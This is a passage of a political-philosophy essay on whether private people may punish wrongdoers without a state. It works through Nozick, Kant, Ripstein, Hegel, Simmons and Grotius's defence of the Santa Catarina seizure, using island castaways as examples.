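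Suppose burning down Martha's hut is a harm of 10, and f(H) is 15. If Ruth is about to burn it by an innocent mistake, *r* is 0, and Martha may harm her by up to 15 to stop her but may not punish her later. If Hugh is about to burn it out of spite, *r* is 1 and the limit is 25. If Martha has to use 20 to stop him, the 5 above f(H) counts toward the 10 he deserves as punishment, leaving 5. In either case, she may use only as much force as she needs, and she must retreat if that would exceed the limit.

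### Dangers that depend on a later decision

An epileptic may have a seizure whatever he decides, but some acts are dangerous only if somebody later chooses to do wrong. If Hugh carves a spear, for example, it will hurt nobody unless he decides to attack someone with it. In chapter 6, Nozick asks whether people may stop acts like this, and he begins with war. Most people think a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not because the neighbour is growing stronger and may attack one day, even if that is quite likely.

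He explained that in the second case the neighbour has not yet decided to do wrong. He proposed that people may not forbid an act that would be harmless without a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. Martha may therefore take away Hugh's spear if he is carving it to kill Ruth, but not because spears tempt people like him. The same reasoning counts against locking up people who seem likely to commit crimes they have not yet decided to commit.

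This principle treats people as able to choose well, and without it almost any tool could be seized. But it works best when there is time to act after the decision. If Martha sees Hugh pick up the spear and run at Ruth, she can still try to stop him. If he were building a device that could destroy the whole village at the press of a lever, waiting for him to decide would mean giving up any defence. It is hard to believe that the villagers must accept this just because he has not made up his mind.

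The principle also does not clearly cover honest mistakes. Suppose Hugh intends to press the lever only when it is safe but judges safety poorly. If he later pressed it at the wrong time, he would be making a mistake rather than choosing to do wrong, so he seems closer to the epileptic than to the man with the spear. The villagers could then forbid the device, and would owe him compensation only if the ban left him at a disadvantage compared with ordinary people, who do not build such things.

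### Why a person may resist an unreliable enforcer

Hugh is still on his way to flog Ruth for cutting his nets. He says that he risks no injustice because she is guilty, and that it is not his fault if Harbour doesn't know it. Whether Harbour must accept this depends on how Hugh found out that she is guilty.

Suppose that Harbour convicts 1 in 100 of the innocent people it tries, and Hugh, who relies on tea leaves and his own suspicions, convicts 1 in 5. Suppose also that both convict 9 in 10 of the guilty. These numbers are invented. The table shows how many of the people they punish would be innocent, depending on how carefully they choose whom to accuse.

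| | Harbour | Hugh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the people accused are guilty | about 1 in 90 | about 1 in 6 |
| One in ten of the people accused is guilty | 1 in 11 | 2 in 3 |

Hugh's error rate is twenty times Harbour's, which is most alarming when he accuses people on slight evidence. In the bottom row, most of the people he flogs are innocent.

Nozick thought that others may stop an enforcer like this even if he punishes someone only once in ten years and so causes no general fear. Ruth need not submit and claim compensation later, because her right not to be punished unjustly would give her little protection if anyone who felt sure of her guilt could flog her first. She has a procedural right to insist that someone establish her guilt by a reliable and fair method.

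A guilty person could use this right to escape a deserved flogging, which may seem odd. Nozick argued that we can instead explain what is wrong with such a punishment by looking at the punisher. Hugh knows that flogging Ruth would wrong her if she is innocent, so he may not do it until he has properly found out whether she is guilty. If he flogs her on the evidence of tea leaves, he acts wrongly even if she happens to be guilty. This is a better basis for Harbour's intervention, since it does not depend on Harbour knowing the truth about the nets.

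Nozick asked how reliable a method of determining guilt must be. He considered the suggestion that everyone has a right to the known method least likely to convict the innocent, but any method becomes safer for the innocent if we also free most convicted people by lottery, and people want protection from criminals too. He imagined each person choosing the method that gives her the smallest total chance of being wrongly punished or becoming a victim of crime, on the simplifying assumption that both are equally bad.

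On this approach, reasonable people can prefer different methods. Suppose that Harbour's method convicts 1 in 100 of the innocent people accused, while Hugh's convicts 1 in 5 but frightens thieves more. Ruth has a 5% chance of being robbed each year under Harbour's method, but only 4.5% if everyone used Hugh's. Because she is respectable, she faces a false accusation only once in fifty years. Her expected number of undeserved harms per year is 0.0502 under Harbour's method and 0.049 under Hugh's, so she should slightly prefer Hugh's, despite its higher rate of false convictions. Giles has the same chances of being robbed, but he has a bad reputation and faces a false accusation every other year. His totals are 0.055 and 0.145, so he should much prefer Harbour's.

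Nozick doubted that the law of nature settles how to weigh these dangers. He concluded that people must tolerate methods in the "neighborhood" of their own, since their own will look slightly too risky to somebody else, but may forbid far riskier ones. Harbour would have to tolerate an enforcer who convicts 1 in 80 innocent people, but could stop one who convicts 1 in 5. Nozick gave no exact cut-off. He also saw that two groups might each sincerely believe their own method safe and the other's dangerous, and might then disagree about any procedure for settling the dispute.

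### How the strongest agency becomes a state

Harbour's clients have given it their right to resist unreliable methods, so it announces that it will punish anyone who uses on them a method it judges unreliable or unfair, or knows too little about. Hill and Hugh have the same right to resist bad methods, but they are too weak to enforce their opinions against Harbour. Nozick writes that the dominant agency alone enforces such prohibitions "as it sees fit". He calls the result a de facto monopoly, because Harbour claims no right that others lack.

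At this point Harbour is what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state, which controls the use of force but protects only its clients. Hugh can no longer punish those clients, so he is at a disadvantage if one of them robs him. The principle of compensation requires Harbour to make up for this, and the cheapest way is probably to protect him against its clients, for less than the normal price if necessary. Once it does, it protects nearly everyone on the island, and Nozick says it has become a minimal state. It still need not interfere when independents quarrel among themselves.

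Nozick can thus answer the anarchists' complaint about taxation. When Ruth's fees help pay for Hugh's protection, she is paying a debt, since Harbour has barred him from private enforcement in order to make her safer.

### Strength, payment and equally reliable rivals

Many critics reject the last stage of this derivation. Rothbard thought that once people may use force against others whose risky activities they fear, they can justify any tyranny. Warren adds that Harbour may suppress even a harmless method merely because it lacks information about it. He would allow force only against aggressive acts, such as a robber's attempt to break into a house, and not against acts that make a crime more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. This distinction is clearer than Nozick's, but it handles some cases badly. A drunk driver isn't attacking anyone, as Warren notices, but few people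 would want to wait until he hits someone before stopping him. Nozick seems right that some risks justify force, though his theory needs a firmer limit on the use of force against unknown risks.

The legal scholar Randy Barnett objected that compensation cannot replace consent. If Hugh takes Ruth's canoe without asking and leaves a fair sum on the beach, he has still stolen it. Eric Mack, in comments to Warren, replied that Barnett begs the question, because Nozick's point is that a compensated ban on certain risky acts does not violate rights. Mack is right about the logic, and the epileptic driver makes Nozick's view plausible. But the epileptic gets money that he can spend on whatever transport he likes, while an independent like Hugh gets the services of the firm that banned his enforcement. Childs joked that Nozick compensates people for having to live under a state by giving them the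 state. According to Warren, Nozick allows an independent to refuse these services, but the ban on his enforcement still stands.

The discount for holdouts will also lead some regular clients to leave and become holdouts, and Harbour may then have to raise its prices for the rest. Harbour could reduce this problem by offering holdouts only a basic service, as long as that service is good enough to make up for what they lost.

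A deeper objection is that strength does not confer authority. Nozick agrees that Harbour has no special right, so he has explained why its judgment prevails but not why anyone should accept it. If Hill hired fifty more guards and became the stronger firm, its judgment would prevail instead, although neither firm would be any wiser or fairer. Simmons argues that showing a state is good to have and arose without injustice does not show that it has a right to rule someone who never agreed to it. In his view, only that person's consent could give it this right. So Harbour may be entitled to stop Hugh from flogging Ruth, as Martha would be if she were strong enough, but Hugh does not owe it obedience in anything else.

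The weaker firm may also be just as reliable as the stronger one. Suppose Harbour and Hill both convict 1 in 100 of the innocent and 9 in 10 of the guilty, and their mistakes are unrelated. Hill tries 200 of Harbour's clients, half of whom are guilty, and convicts 90 guilty people and 1 innocent one. Harbour then retries those 91 people. It almost certainly acquits the innocent one, but it also acquits about 9 of the guilty, because it misses 1 in 10. It concludes that Hill wrongly convicted 10 of the 91, when the true number is 1. Hill would make the same mistake about Harbour. Each firm would honestly overestimate the other's wrongful convictions by a factor of about ten, and the stronger would shut the weaker one down.

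Nozick's own rule about neighbouring methods forbids this, since Harbour should tolerate a method as good as its own. But if Harbour did tolerate it, Hill could go on punishing Harbour's clients, and, as Warren points out, even the de facto monopoly would be in doubt. The derivation therefore works only if Harbour acts on its belief about Hill's reliability, whether or not that belief is true. Harbour could instead agree with Hill on a court to decide disputed cases, as evenly matched firms do in Nozick's story. But those firms do so to avoid fights that neither can win, and a firm that always wins doesn't have that reason to let anyone else judge it.

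## Kant's case against enforcement on private judgment

Nozick's story ends with a firm whose judgment prevails because nobody can defeat it. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that no private judgment could bind other people, however strong or well informed the person who made it. On his view, Ruth may fight Hugh off if he attacks her. But once he has gone off with the canoe, she has no right to force him to return it, and Martha has no right to punish him, because the castaways have no common laws, no court and no public power to enforce a court's decisions. Kant called life under such institutions the civil condition, and argued that people who cannot avoid one another have a duty to create it.

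Kant set out the argument in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), also translated as *Science of Right*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he held that everyone has an innate right to freedom and must enter a civil condition to preserve it. He defined freedom as independence from other people's choices, as far as this is compatible with the same independence for everyone else.

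Kant also held that having a right is the same thing as being entitled to compel others to respect it. A creditor with a right to his money may force the debtor to pay, not just appeal to his conscience. So if nobody may rightfully use force to enforce a claim, the claim is not yet a right in the full sense.

Ruth has a right to her own body without doing anything to get it. If Hugh wrenches an apple out of her hand, he wrongs her person, whoever owns the apple. But if she says the apple is hers, she means that he would wrong her by taking it even after she has put it down and walked away. Kant calls this an acquired right, and he thought people could not fully have such rights without a civil condition.

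### One person's will cannot bind the rest

Suppose Ruth hauls a drifting log ashore and announces that it is hers. In §8 Kant points out that such a declaration claims to impose a new duty on everyone else. If her claim holds, Hugh may no longer cut up the log for firewood, as he could have yesterday, even when Ruth is asleep on the other side of the island. Kant argues that her decision alone cannot impose this duty, because a single will that served as a compulsory law for everyone would violate their freedom. The duty has to come from a common will that includes Hugh's as well as hers.

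A majority does not solve the problem. If everyone else on the island ordered Ruth off land she had settled, Kant says in §9, their will would still be one-sided and would have no more authority than hers.

Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by working on them, as long as they leave enough for others. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book *Force and Freedom* (2009), that this does not meet Kant's difficulty. He says that leaving plenty of logs for Hugh makes his new duty less of a burden, but does not explain how Ruth could impose it.

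Simmons argued that people put others under new duties on their own initiative all the time. His examples include someone who occupies a public tennis court to practise serving, an inventor who registers a patent, and a collector who buys a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein answers that tennis courts and patent offices depend on a public authority, which also sets the rules for using them. The stamp collector gives nobody a new duty, since the others already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to someone else.

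These answers seem right, and they also deal with a case that needs no public authority. If Hugh sits down under the only shady tree, the others have to walk around him, but they already had a duty not to push him. That duty applies under the tree only while he sits there, whereas Ruth's log is supposed to stay hers when she leaves.

On Ripstein's reading of Kant, a public rule may allow everyone to acquire unowned things, so the castaways need not hold a vote before anyone takes a log. When Ruth uses the rule, she acts on her own, but with a power that everyone, including Hugh, has conferred on her. The public authority cannot forbid all ownership, because people need to be able to use things for their own purposes, but it can settle details such as what counts as taking possession of a field.

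### The need for assurance

Even if everyone agrees which canoe is Ruth's and which is Hugh's, Kant holds in §8 that Ruth need not leave Hugh's canoe alone unless she has a guarantee that others will do the same for her. Ripstein explains that if she respects Hugh's property while he helps himself to hers, she lets him use her for his purposes. She may still choose to respect it out of kindness, and doing so may be prudent if he has guard dogs and weapons. But he has no standing to demand it, since he does not accept the same limit himself.

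This resembles Hobbes's worry that anyone who keeps an agreement first risks being cheated, but Hobbes was asking what it is sensible to do, while Kant was asking what people may force one another to do. Kant's answer is the same for both parties. Ruth may not use force to keep Hugh from a canoe she has left on the beach, and if she tries, he may resist her.

Only a public power that protects everyone's belongings can provide the guarantee. In Ripstein's account it does so mainly by giving victims a remedy, such as returning or replacing the canoe. He compares this to a noon appointment, where someone who is late still has to turn up at 12:15 because the duty survives being missed. Ruth's right likewise survives the theft, and the remedy makes it effective again. Discouraging other thieves is a secondary benefit.

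Ripstein writes as if the remedy were certain, but no real state recovers every stolen canoe. If assurance required certain recovery, hardly anyone would have a duty to respect property. Kantians should say that assurance consists in a public authority that enforces everyone's claims on the same terms, even though it sometimes fails. This more modest requirement fits the earlier conclusion that a weak government still counts as a government.

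### Disputes between honest people

Kant's third difficulty is that people can agree on the rules and still disagree about what they require. In §39 he describes someone who buys a horse at a public market and later learns that it was stolen. The buyer can say he took nothing from anyone, followed the usual terms of sale, and could not have investigated every past owner, since the search would never end. The original owner can reply that she never gave the horse up, and that a thief cannot sell what is not his. Kant thought a court should let the buyer keep a horse bought under the market's regulations, and leave the owner to claim against the seller.

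Without a court, neither party to a dispute has to accept the other's view. Ripstein stresses that the problem goes beyond finding out the truth. A rule does not settle how it applies to a particular case, and adding a rule about how to apply it raises the same question again. So there may be no single answer until somebody with authority gives one. He says a court's final decision binds both parties because the court has authority to decide for everyone, even though it can make mistakes.

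This is where Kant differs most from Nozick, who asked how reliable an enforcer must be. Suppose the firms Harbour and Hill disagree about where Ruth's garden ends and Hugh's begins. Better investigation would help if a boundary stone had gone missing. But if there never was an agreed boundary, even a perfectly reliable firm would have nothing to find, and the stronger firm would be imposing a line.

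### Why good people would need a court too

Locke recommended government largely because people favour themselves when they judge their own cases. Kant argues in §44 that even perfectly fair people would need government, because each would do what seemed right to him, independently of what others thought. Fair people might quarrel less often, but the outcome of their disagreements would still depend on who was stronger or more willing to give way.

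Some of what Kant wrote does not fit this argument neatly. In §42 he says that nobody needs to wait for bitter experience before demanding security from his neighbours, since he can see in himself the human inclination to lord it over others. This sounds like Locke's argument from human weakness. In earlier lectures on natural right, which Ripstein quotes, Kant said that a civil state would be unnecessary if everyone had the same insight into right and the same good will.

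Ripstein thinks Kant had given up this view by 1797, and §44 supports him. But the earlier and later positions are closer than they look. People with exactly the same insight would never disagree about the horse, so they would need no judge. Good will alone does not produce that agreement, and Kant's mature argument assumes only that good people may still judge differently.

### The duty to leave the state of nature

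In §42 Kant concludes that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and enter a civil condition, in which a court can decide what belongs to whom. In §41 he contrasts this duty with marriage and other private associations, which can exist without a state. Nobody has a duty to marry, but everyone who might come into relations of right with others, even involuntarily, has a duty to enter a civil condition with them.

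In *The Postulate of Public Right*, Capps and Rivers (2024) emphasise that Kant treats this claim as a postulate of practical reason. It is therefore not advice to accept a good bargain, and the castaways cannot excuse themselves by showing that they get along well enough without a court. Kant also concludes that Ruth may use force to make Hugh join, which Locke would have rejected because he required consent.

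Although nobody has a full right to a canoe in the state of nature, Kant argues in §§9 and 44 that people there already have provisional rights. Ruth claims the canoe in anticipation of a law that could confirm her claim, as a settler might stake out land before there is a land registry. Provisional rights give a civil condition something to protect, and Kant grants that without them there would be no duty to leave the state of nature.

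A civil condition needs a legislature to make the rules, an executive to enforce them and a court to apply them. On Ripstein's reading, the legislature addresses the problem of one person's will binding others, the executive addresses the problem of assurance, and the court addresses the problem of disputes. He explains that Kant wanted to keep these powers apart because a ruler who may change the rules while deciding Hugh's case is not applying a law to him.

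Kant's account of who makes the laws is much less attractive. In §46 he says that only the united will of the people may legislate, but he denies the vote to servants, apprentices and all women. Ruth and Martha would have to obey laws they had no vote on. He also argues that subjects may complain about a ruler who breaks the law but may not actively resist him, because anyone with the authority to resist would be the real sovereign. Locke let the people judge in such a case, which seems wiser, since a ruler who ignores the law no longer gives his subjects what the civil condition was meant to provide.

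### Private punishment as revenge

G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) added an argument about how private punishment looks to the person who suffers it. In §102 of his *Philosophy of Right*, he says that where there are no magistrates or laws, punishment always takes the form of revenge. Revenge may be just in its content, because the offender gets what he deserves, but the offender sees it only as the act of one particular person. It therefore becomes "a new transgression", which calls for further revenge, and the cycle may pass from one generation to the next.

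Suppose Ruth flogs Hugh for stealing the canoe, giving him exactly as many blows as a fair court would have ordered. Hugh's cousin sees only that Ruth has beaten a member of his family, and he beats her in return. She now has an injury of her own to avenge. Hegel adds that victims tend to see the wrong done to them as unlimited, and so go too far. For both reasons he thought that justice needs a judge, who is also a particular person but whose will is "the universal will of the law".

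The prediction is too sweeping, since some offenders accept punishment from their neighbours. Hegel's argument also works better against Ruth than against Martha, who has no injury of her own to avenge. But even Martha cannot show Hugh's cousin that she acted for the law and not out of spite or friendship with Ruth. A court can at least point to a rule that it announced beforehand and applies to everyone.

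Hegel thought punishment should follow from the criminal's own act, as something he has in effect consented to by committing it. Locke thought punishment exists to restrain people, and compared a murderer with a lion or a tiger. Hegel says in §100 that punishing a man merely to deter or reform him, or to make him harmless like a dangerous animal, fails to honour him as a rational being.

### Recent versions of the argument

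Ripstein defends Kant's argument as a claim about what it is for several people to have rights at once, and he distinguishes it from theories that start from disagreement about justice. Anna Stilz, in *Liberal Loyalty* (2009), also begins with Kant, but she gives more weight to the danger of living under someone else's interpretation of one's rights. She draws on Jean-Jacques Rousseau to explain why citizens owe obedience to their own state in particular, which they sustain together as a democratic people. Her version therefore requires a government to do more than settle disputes by law.

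In *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions* (2008), the Israeli legal theorist Alon Harel argues that a criminal penalty has to express the state's judgment that the act was wrong. Suppose a court orders Giles's neighbours to shame him in public for theft. Conscientious neighbours will first ask themselves whether he deserves it. If they go ahead, they will be acting on their own verdict, and his punishment will no longer express the court's condemnation.

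In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli argues that governments partly recreate the state of nature when they hand public functions to private firms. A company that runs a prison must make many decisions that the law doesn't fully settle, such as whether a prisoner has misbehaved. If its employees make these decisions as private agents, the prisoner is subject to their unilateral will, even though the state hired the company.

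Harel and Cordelli are thus criticising private agents who work for an existing state, and their arguments do not transfer easily to an island without one. Harel's argument shows at most that Martha can't express a state's condemnation of Hugh. A follower of Locke can answer that she doesn't need to, since her purpose is to stop him from stealing again. Cordelli's worry about discretion applies more directly. Locke's law of nature does not specify whether Hugh should do ten days of work or twenty, so any sentence Martha chooses is partly her own invention.

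### Simmons on consent and legitimacy

Simmons also directs his objection to Nozick, that a state can be good to have without having a right to rule, at Kant's followers. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) argues that contemporary philosophers, most of whom follow Kant in spirit, fail to separate the question of whether the state is justified from the question of whether a particular state is legitimate. Justifying the state means answering the anarchist by showing that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than any arrangement without one. Whether a particular state is legitimate depends on its actual dealings with the people it rules. For Locke and Simmons, it has a right to their obedience only if they freely consented, and only while it keeps to the terms.

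Suppose the other castaways form a fair and efficient commonwealth, and Hugh refuses to join. Even if he would be better off as a member, that does not mean he must pay its taxes, any more than he must buy from the island's best boatbuilder. But Kant can reply that Hugh is doing more than declining a service. If he fishes the same reef as the others, he wrongs them by refusing a common court, because he leaves everyone's share of the reef, including his own, to be settled by private judgment.

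Kant's duty covers only people who cannot avoid each other, so it does not apply to Hugh if he lives on a distant shore and never meets the others. If they meet every day, it is hard to see why his refusal should leave the rest with no settled rights against him. Kant's argument is stronger in this case, although it supports a common court for disputes about the reef more clearly than it supports everything else a state might demand of him.

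It also leaves open which state he should join. Kant tells Hugh to enter a civil condition with the people he cannot avoid, but Hugh may have neighbours in equally fair commonwealths to his east and west. Simmons presses this objection in a later book, *Boundaries of Authority*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that the Kantian tradition cannot plausibly explain how a state comes to rule a particular population and territory. Consent does explain it, since people belong to the state they agreed to join. Stilz appeals to shared citizenship to fill the same gap, but this works better for existing citizens than for someone like Hugh, who has never been a citizen of any state.

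Consent is a demanding standard, though, since most people never chose the state they live in, as Simmons himself points out. In *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, Fives describes Simmons's position as the view that there is no duty to obey the law as things stand, because legal obligations are legitimate only when most or many citizens have voluntarily accepted them. Fives suggests that authority may instead have several grounds, including distributive justice, and that other reasons can defeat even voluntarily accepted obligations. That seems more plausible than basing authority on consent alone, although it gives up the simple test that made Simmons's view attractive.

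Simmons's conclusion is less drastic than it sounds for crimes like theft, because a Lockean state needs consent to monopolize punishment but not to stop a thief. Lockeans can add that Hugh knew whose canoe he was taking, and that taking it was wrong even without a legislature to forbid it. The stolen horse is a difficult case, but it doesn't show that every case is difficult.

Ripstein partly agrees. He says that concepts of right settle some disputes by themselves, and that a person who "disagrees" that murder is prohibited should be met with force rather than argument. But he means force that a civil condition authorises. He also claims that private enforcement of property is unilateral even when everyone knows the facts. That claim rests on the need for assurance, which applies only to acquired rights.

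### What Kantians allow before there is a court

In the state of nature, Kant still allows anyone to resist an attack on his own body and to keep hold of what he is carrying, since others cannot take it without touching him. Ripstein even says that a person who faces apparent aggression may "shoot first and ask questions later". In a country with courts, someone who claims self-defence has to prove it afterwards, but on the island each person is the only judge of whether he is under attack.

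On this view, if Ruth reaches for a knife to gut a fish and Hugh thinks she is about to stab him, he may strike at her, and she may then defend herself. Both act in good faith, and for Ripstein the question of who was the aggressor has no answer beyond what seems right to each of them. Locke would say that Hugh was mistaken, which is the more natural view here because Ruth did nothing wrong, but without a judge she cannot make Hugh accept it.

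Kant is also more permissive than Locke about property in one respect. He says in §9 that someone ready to enter a civil condition may resist people who refuse to join and disturb her possession. So if Ruth proposes a court and Hugh rejects it, she has a better claim to keep him off her land than if she had rejected it too. According to §42, people who all prefer to go on without laws do one another no injustice by fighting, though they do wrong in the highest degree by choosing to remain in that condition.

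Kant's most far-reaching permission is to force others into a civil condition. Ruth may force Hugh into one even if he has committed no offence. Locke forbids force against a peaceful neighbour in the state of nature, but Kant permits it if the neighbour refuses to accept common laws.

A strong person could easily abuse Kant's argument by calling his own rule a civil condition. The argument gives some protection against this because it permits force only to bring people under laws that bind everyone, including whoever uses the force. If Hugh makes the others obey him and exempts himself, he has imposed another unilateral will. But Kant also warns subjects not to inquire too closely into how an existing power began, so he offers little help to people whose founder turned out to be a tyrant. In §93, Hegel describes a right of heroes to found states by force before there was any law, and adds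 that there can be no more heroes once a state exists.

### A murder on the island

Suppose Hugh kills Giles in daylight, in front of Ruth and Martha. He does not deny it and does not try to attack anyone else. Locke lets either woman punish him, as far as restraint requires. This case is awkward for Kant, because Giles did not need to acquire his right to life and nothing about what happened is indeterminate. Ripstein admits that the right to one's own person gives no direct argument for creating a civil condition.

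Ripstein still denies that there is a remedy for a completed wrong. He argues that damages would require settled ownership of whatever changes hands, and the state of nature has none. That explains why Martha may not seize Hugh's canoe for Giles's family, but not why she may not lock him up, since that transfers no property. Ripstein also says that nobody can hinder a wrong once it is over. But this shows only that punishing Hugh does not defend Giles, and Locke never claimed that it did.

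A Kantian needs a further premise, that only a public authority can punish. Kant held this view, since he defined the right to punish as a ruler's right against a subject. He also imagined an island people who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, and he said they must first execute the last murderer in their prison. He seems to assume that nobody could do it afterwards. A Lockean will find that hard to believe, because the murderer's guilt and the evidence would be the same.

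Kant does allow Ruth and Martha to compel Hugh to enter a civil condition with them, and they may then set up a court and try him. But this court would consist of the same women who saw the murder and want to punish him. *The Power of Public Positions* raises the general problem that it is unclear how mere institutions could make the difference Kantians need, then sketches a reply for them. Ripstein's account of officials suggests one answer, which is that a judge may do only what the law allows, whereas a private person acts on her own initiative. Hugh would get a hearing, and Ruth would face the same law if she killed someone.

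Those are real improvements, though with three people they depend almost entirely on the women's self-restraint. The new court's power to punish a killing that took place before it existed is also doubtful, since Ripstein says that a state should decide such cases by laws it has laid down in advance. A Kantian might reply that everyone already knew murder was wrong, and that the court only gives public force to an existing rule. This is a sensible reply, but a Kantian who makes it accepts Locke's view that the rule did not need a legislature, while still denying that Martha could have carried out the penalty on her own authority.

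The difference is sharper if Hugh kills Martha as well. Ruth then cannot set up a court with a judge other than herself or Hugh. On the Kantian view she may defend herself, and she has good reason to treat any sudden movement by Hugh as an attack. But if he stays quiet on his side of the island, she may not go and kill him for what he has done. Locke would let her do so if nothing milder would keep her safe. If Hugh became too weak to hurt anyone, though, even Locke would give her no reason to punish him, because she would need no protection and there would be nobody to deter.

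## Enforcement between states that share no court

Locke and Kant agreed that independent states are in much the same position as Ruth and Hugh on the island, because no court has authority over them. The question of whether Martha may punish Hugh therefore also arises in war and diplomacy. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645) gave the same answer as Locke more than eighty years earlier, while defending merchants who wanted to keep a captured ship.

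### Grotius and the *Santa Catarina*

In February 1603 the Dutch captain Jacob van Heemskerck attacked a Portuguese merchant ship, the *Santa Catarina*, in the Strait of Singapore, and its crew surrendered by nightfall. The ship and its cargo sold in Amsterdam for more than three million guilders, about £300,000 at the time, according to van Ittersum's *Grotius on Prize and Booty* (2006). Van Heemskerck had no commission to attack Portuguese shipping. His employers had forbidden him to use force except in self-defence or to recover damages, and the Portuguese had done nothing to him, his crew or his cargo.

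An Amsterdam court awarded the prize to the captain, his crew and the directors of the Dutch East India Company, into which his employers had merged. The directors also wanted support from the public and from the kings of France and England. In 1604 a friend with connections to the company asked Grotius, then a little-known lawyer of twenty-one, for a short, angry pamphlet. Grotius instead wrote a 163-folio treatise on the law of war. Apart from one chapter, which he published in 1609 as *The Free Sea*, it stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century, so Locke almost certainly never read most of it.

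In *Commentary on the Law of Prize and Booty*, Grotius's main obstacle is a principle he accepts himself, that nobody may enforce a right by force until a judge has heard the case. A private war can never meet this condition, because the power to judge belongs to the state. He answers that the requirement lapses when there is no judge to go to, and he describes two ways this can happen.

Courts may be unavailable only briefly. Someone who is attacked, or whose debtor is about to flee, may act at once but must go to a judge as soon as possible. A person may seize an escaping criminal, for example, if he hands him over immediately. Courts may also be unavailable for longer, either because nobody has jurisdiction, as in deserts, on some islands and on the open sea, or because a judge's subjects ignore him or he has no time to hear the case. Under these conditions, Grotius argued, people return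 to the way things were before there were courts, when each person enforced his own rights.

Enforcement includes defending oneself, recovering property and collecting debts. Punishment was harder to justify, because many writers thought only a state could punish. Grotius replied with two arguments that Locke would also use. One relied on the rule that nobody can transfer a power he never had, and the other on the fact that states punish foreigners. He answered the objection that punishment serves the good of a state by arguing that all human beings belong to a larger commonwealth, and that a private person who punishes acts for everyone's good, as he does when he kills a snake.

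Grotius's example was Julius Caesar, who as a private citizen raised a fleet and caught the pirates who had once held him captive. When the Roman governor neglected to punish them, Caesar put to sea again and crucified them. Grotius thought such cases would be rare and required the private punisher to be as scrupulous as a judge. He also warned that people who avenge their own injuries find it hard to stay moderate, which implies that Martha would be a safer judge of Hugh than Ruth would be.

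In chapter 12 he applied this to the company. He asked his readers to forget that the Dutch were at war with Portugal, and to imagine that the company's members were French, German, English or Venetian. Would the capture still be just? He argued that it would:

1. Whatever one person may do, a group of people may do together.
2. The law of nature allows every nation to trade with every other. God gave different regions different goods so that people would need each other.
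3. The Portuguese had no right to keep others out of the East Indies. They did not own the islands, which had rulers and laws of their own, and nobody can own the sea.
4. By using violence to keep the Dutch away, they broke the law of nature.
5. No effective judge could call them to account, so the company could fight them and take compensation.

As van Ittersum points out, a trading company may therefore make war on the agents of a sovereign state to enforce natural law.

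The argument is weak because only one side judged the case. The evidence against the Portuguese came from sworn statements by Dutch merchants and sailors, which the directors had collected for the purpose. Grotius, following the courtroom orators of ancient Rome, thought it enough to present some of the facts. Since van Heemskerck had suffered no injury himself, the case depended on wrongs to others, such as the execution of seventeen Dutch sailors at Macao and attacks on islanders who traded with the Dutch. Those were serious wrongs, but nobody heard the Portuguese side before van Heemskerck opened fire.

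The company also stood to gain, and so did the family of its lawyer, Grotius. Tuck (2005), in *Grotius and the Laws of War II*, notes that his family owned shares in the company and sat on the board of its Delft chamber. Grotius later drafted letters for the directors promising Asian rulers naval support and asking them to sell their spices only to the Dutch. The company would then have been enforcing free trade against the Portuguese to replace their monopoly with its own.

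Locke's version of the right would have helped the company less. Under §145 of the *Second Treatise*, the commonwealth takes over its members' disputes with outsiders, so Dutch merchants would have had to leave their disputes with the Portuguese to the Dutch government. Grotius held that the private right revived wherever a court was out of reach, even for people who had a government at home.

### Punishing wrongs done to strangers

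Grotius reworked these ideas in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). According to Tesón's *Hugo Grotius on War and the State* (2014), the book recognises only self-defence, the recovery of what is ours, and punishment as just causes of war. Neither fear of a neighbour's growing power nor the belief that a territory's owners are fools justifies war.

In Book II, chapter 20, Grotius claims that kings may punish grave violations of the law of nature even when neither they nor their subjects are the victims. His examples include pirates, cannibals and people who treat their parents inhumanly. He adds that it is more honourable to avenge wrongs done to others than wrongs done to oneself, because a ruler who is not the victim is less likely to go too far. He knew that several Spanish theologians, including Francisco de Vitoria, disagreed. They required the punisher to have suffered an injury or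 to have jurisdiction over the offender.

The same reasoning supports intervention on behalf of a tyrant's subjects. Tesón quotes Grotius's condition that the ruler's conduct must be such as "no Good Man living can approve", and notes that Grotius allowed foreign rulers to intervene even where the subjects may not revolt. This is the reverse of Locke's view, which gives the victims a right to resist and, on one reading, denies their neighbours' government any power to punish on their behalf. Locke's view seems better, because the people who suffer under a ruler know more about what he does than a foreign king does, and have less to gain by inventing crimes.

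A foreign king who claims to act for strangers is hard to contradict. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel still listed punishment among the aims of offensive war, but only for an injury the offending nation "has done us". He thought Grotius's wider doctrine would give fanatics and ambitious rulers endless pretexts.

### The charge that the doctrine served empire

Richard Tuck describes Hugo Grotius as much more of an apologist for aggression and violence than many of his contemporaries. In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1999), Tuck argues that a right to punish breaches of natural law anywhere suited Europeans who wanted to make war on peoples they called barbarous. Edward Keene's *Beyond the Anarchical Society* likewise argues that the theory of rights in Grotius's *Commentary* is inherently linked to Dutch imperialism and colonialism.

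The brief for the company partly supports these critics. Grotius cites with approval Vitoria's view that the Spaniards might have had just grounds for war if American Indians had refused to let them travel, settle or trade. On this view, a people commits an offence simply by refusing to admit strangers, and the strangers may judge the offence themselves. But other passages count against reading the brief as a general licence for conquest. Grotius insists that the peoples of the East Indies owned their lands and governed themselves, whatever their religion, and that neither discovery nor a gift from the Pope could take these rights away. He also quotes Plutarch's remark that talk of civilising barbarians is a cloak for greed.

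James Tully made a related case against Locke in *Rediscovering America*, a 1993 essay. Locke had been secretary to the proprietors of the colony of Carolina, and Tully argues that his theory closely fits the interests of English settlers because of how it defines government and property. Locke expected a government to have settled laws and standing judges, so he described many American peoples as still living in a state of nature. He also thought that people come to own land by cultivating it, so he treated hunting grounds as land that anyone might enclose. Under this theory, a hunter who pulls down a settler's fence offends against the law of nature, and every settler may punish him.

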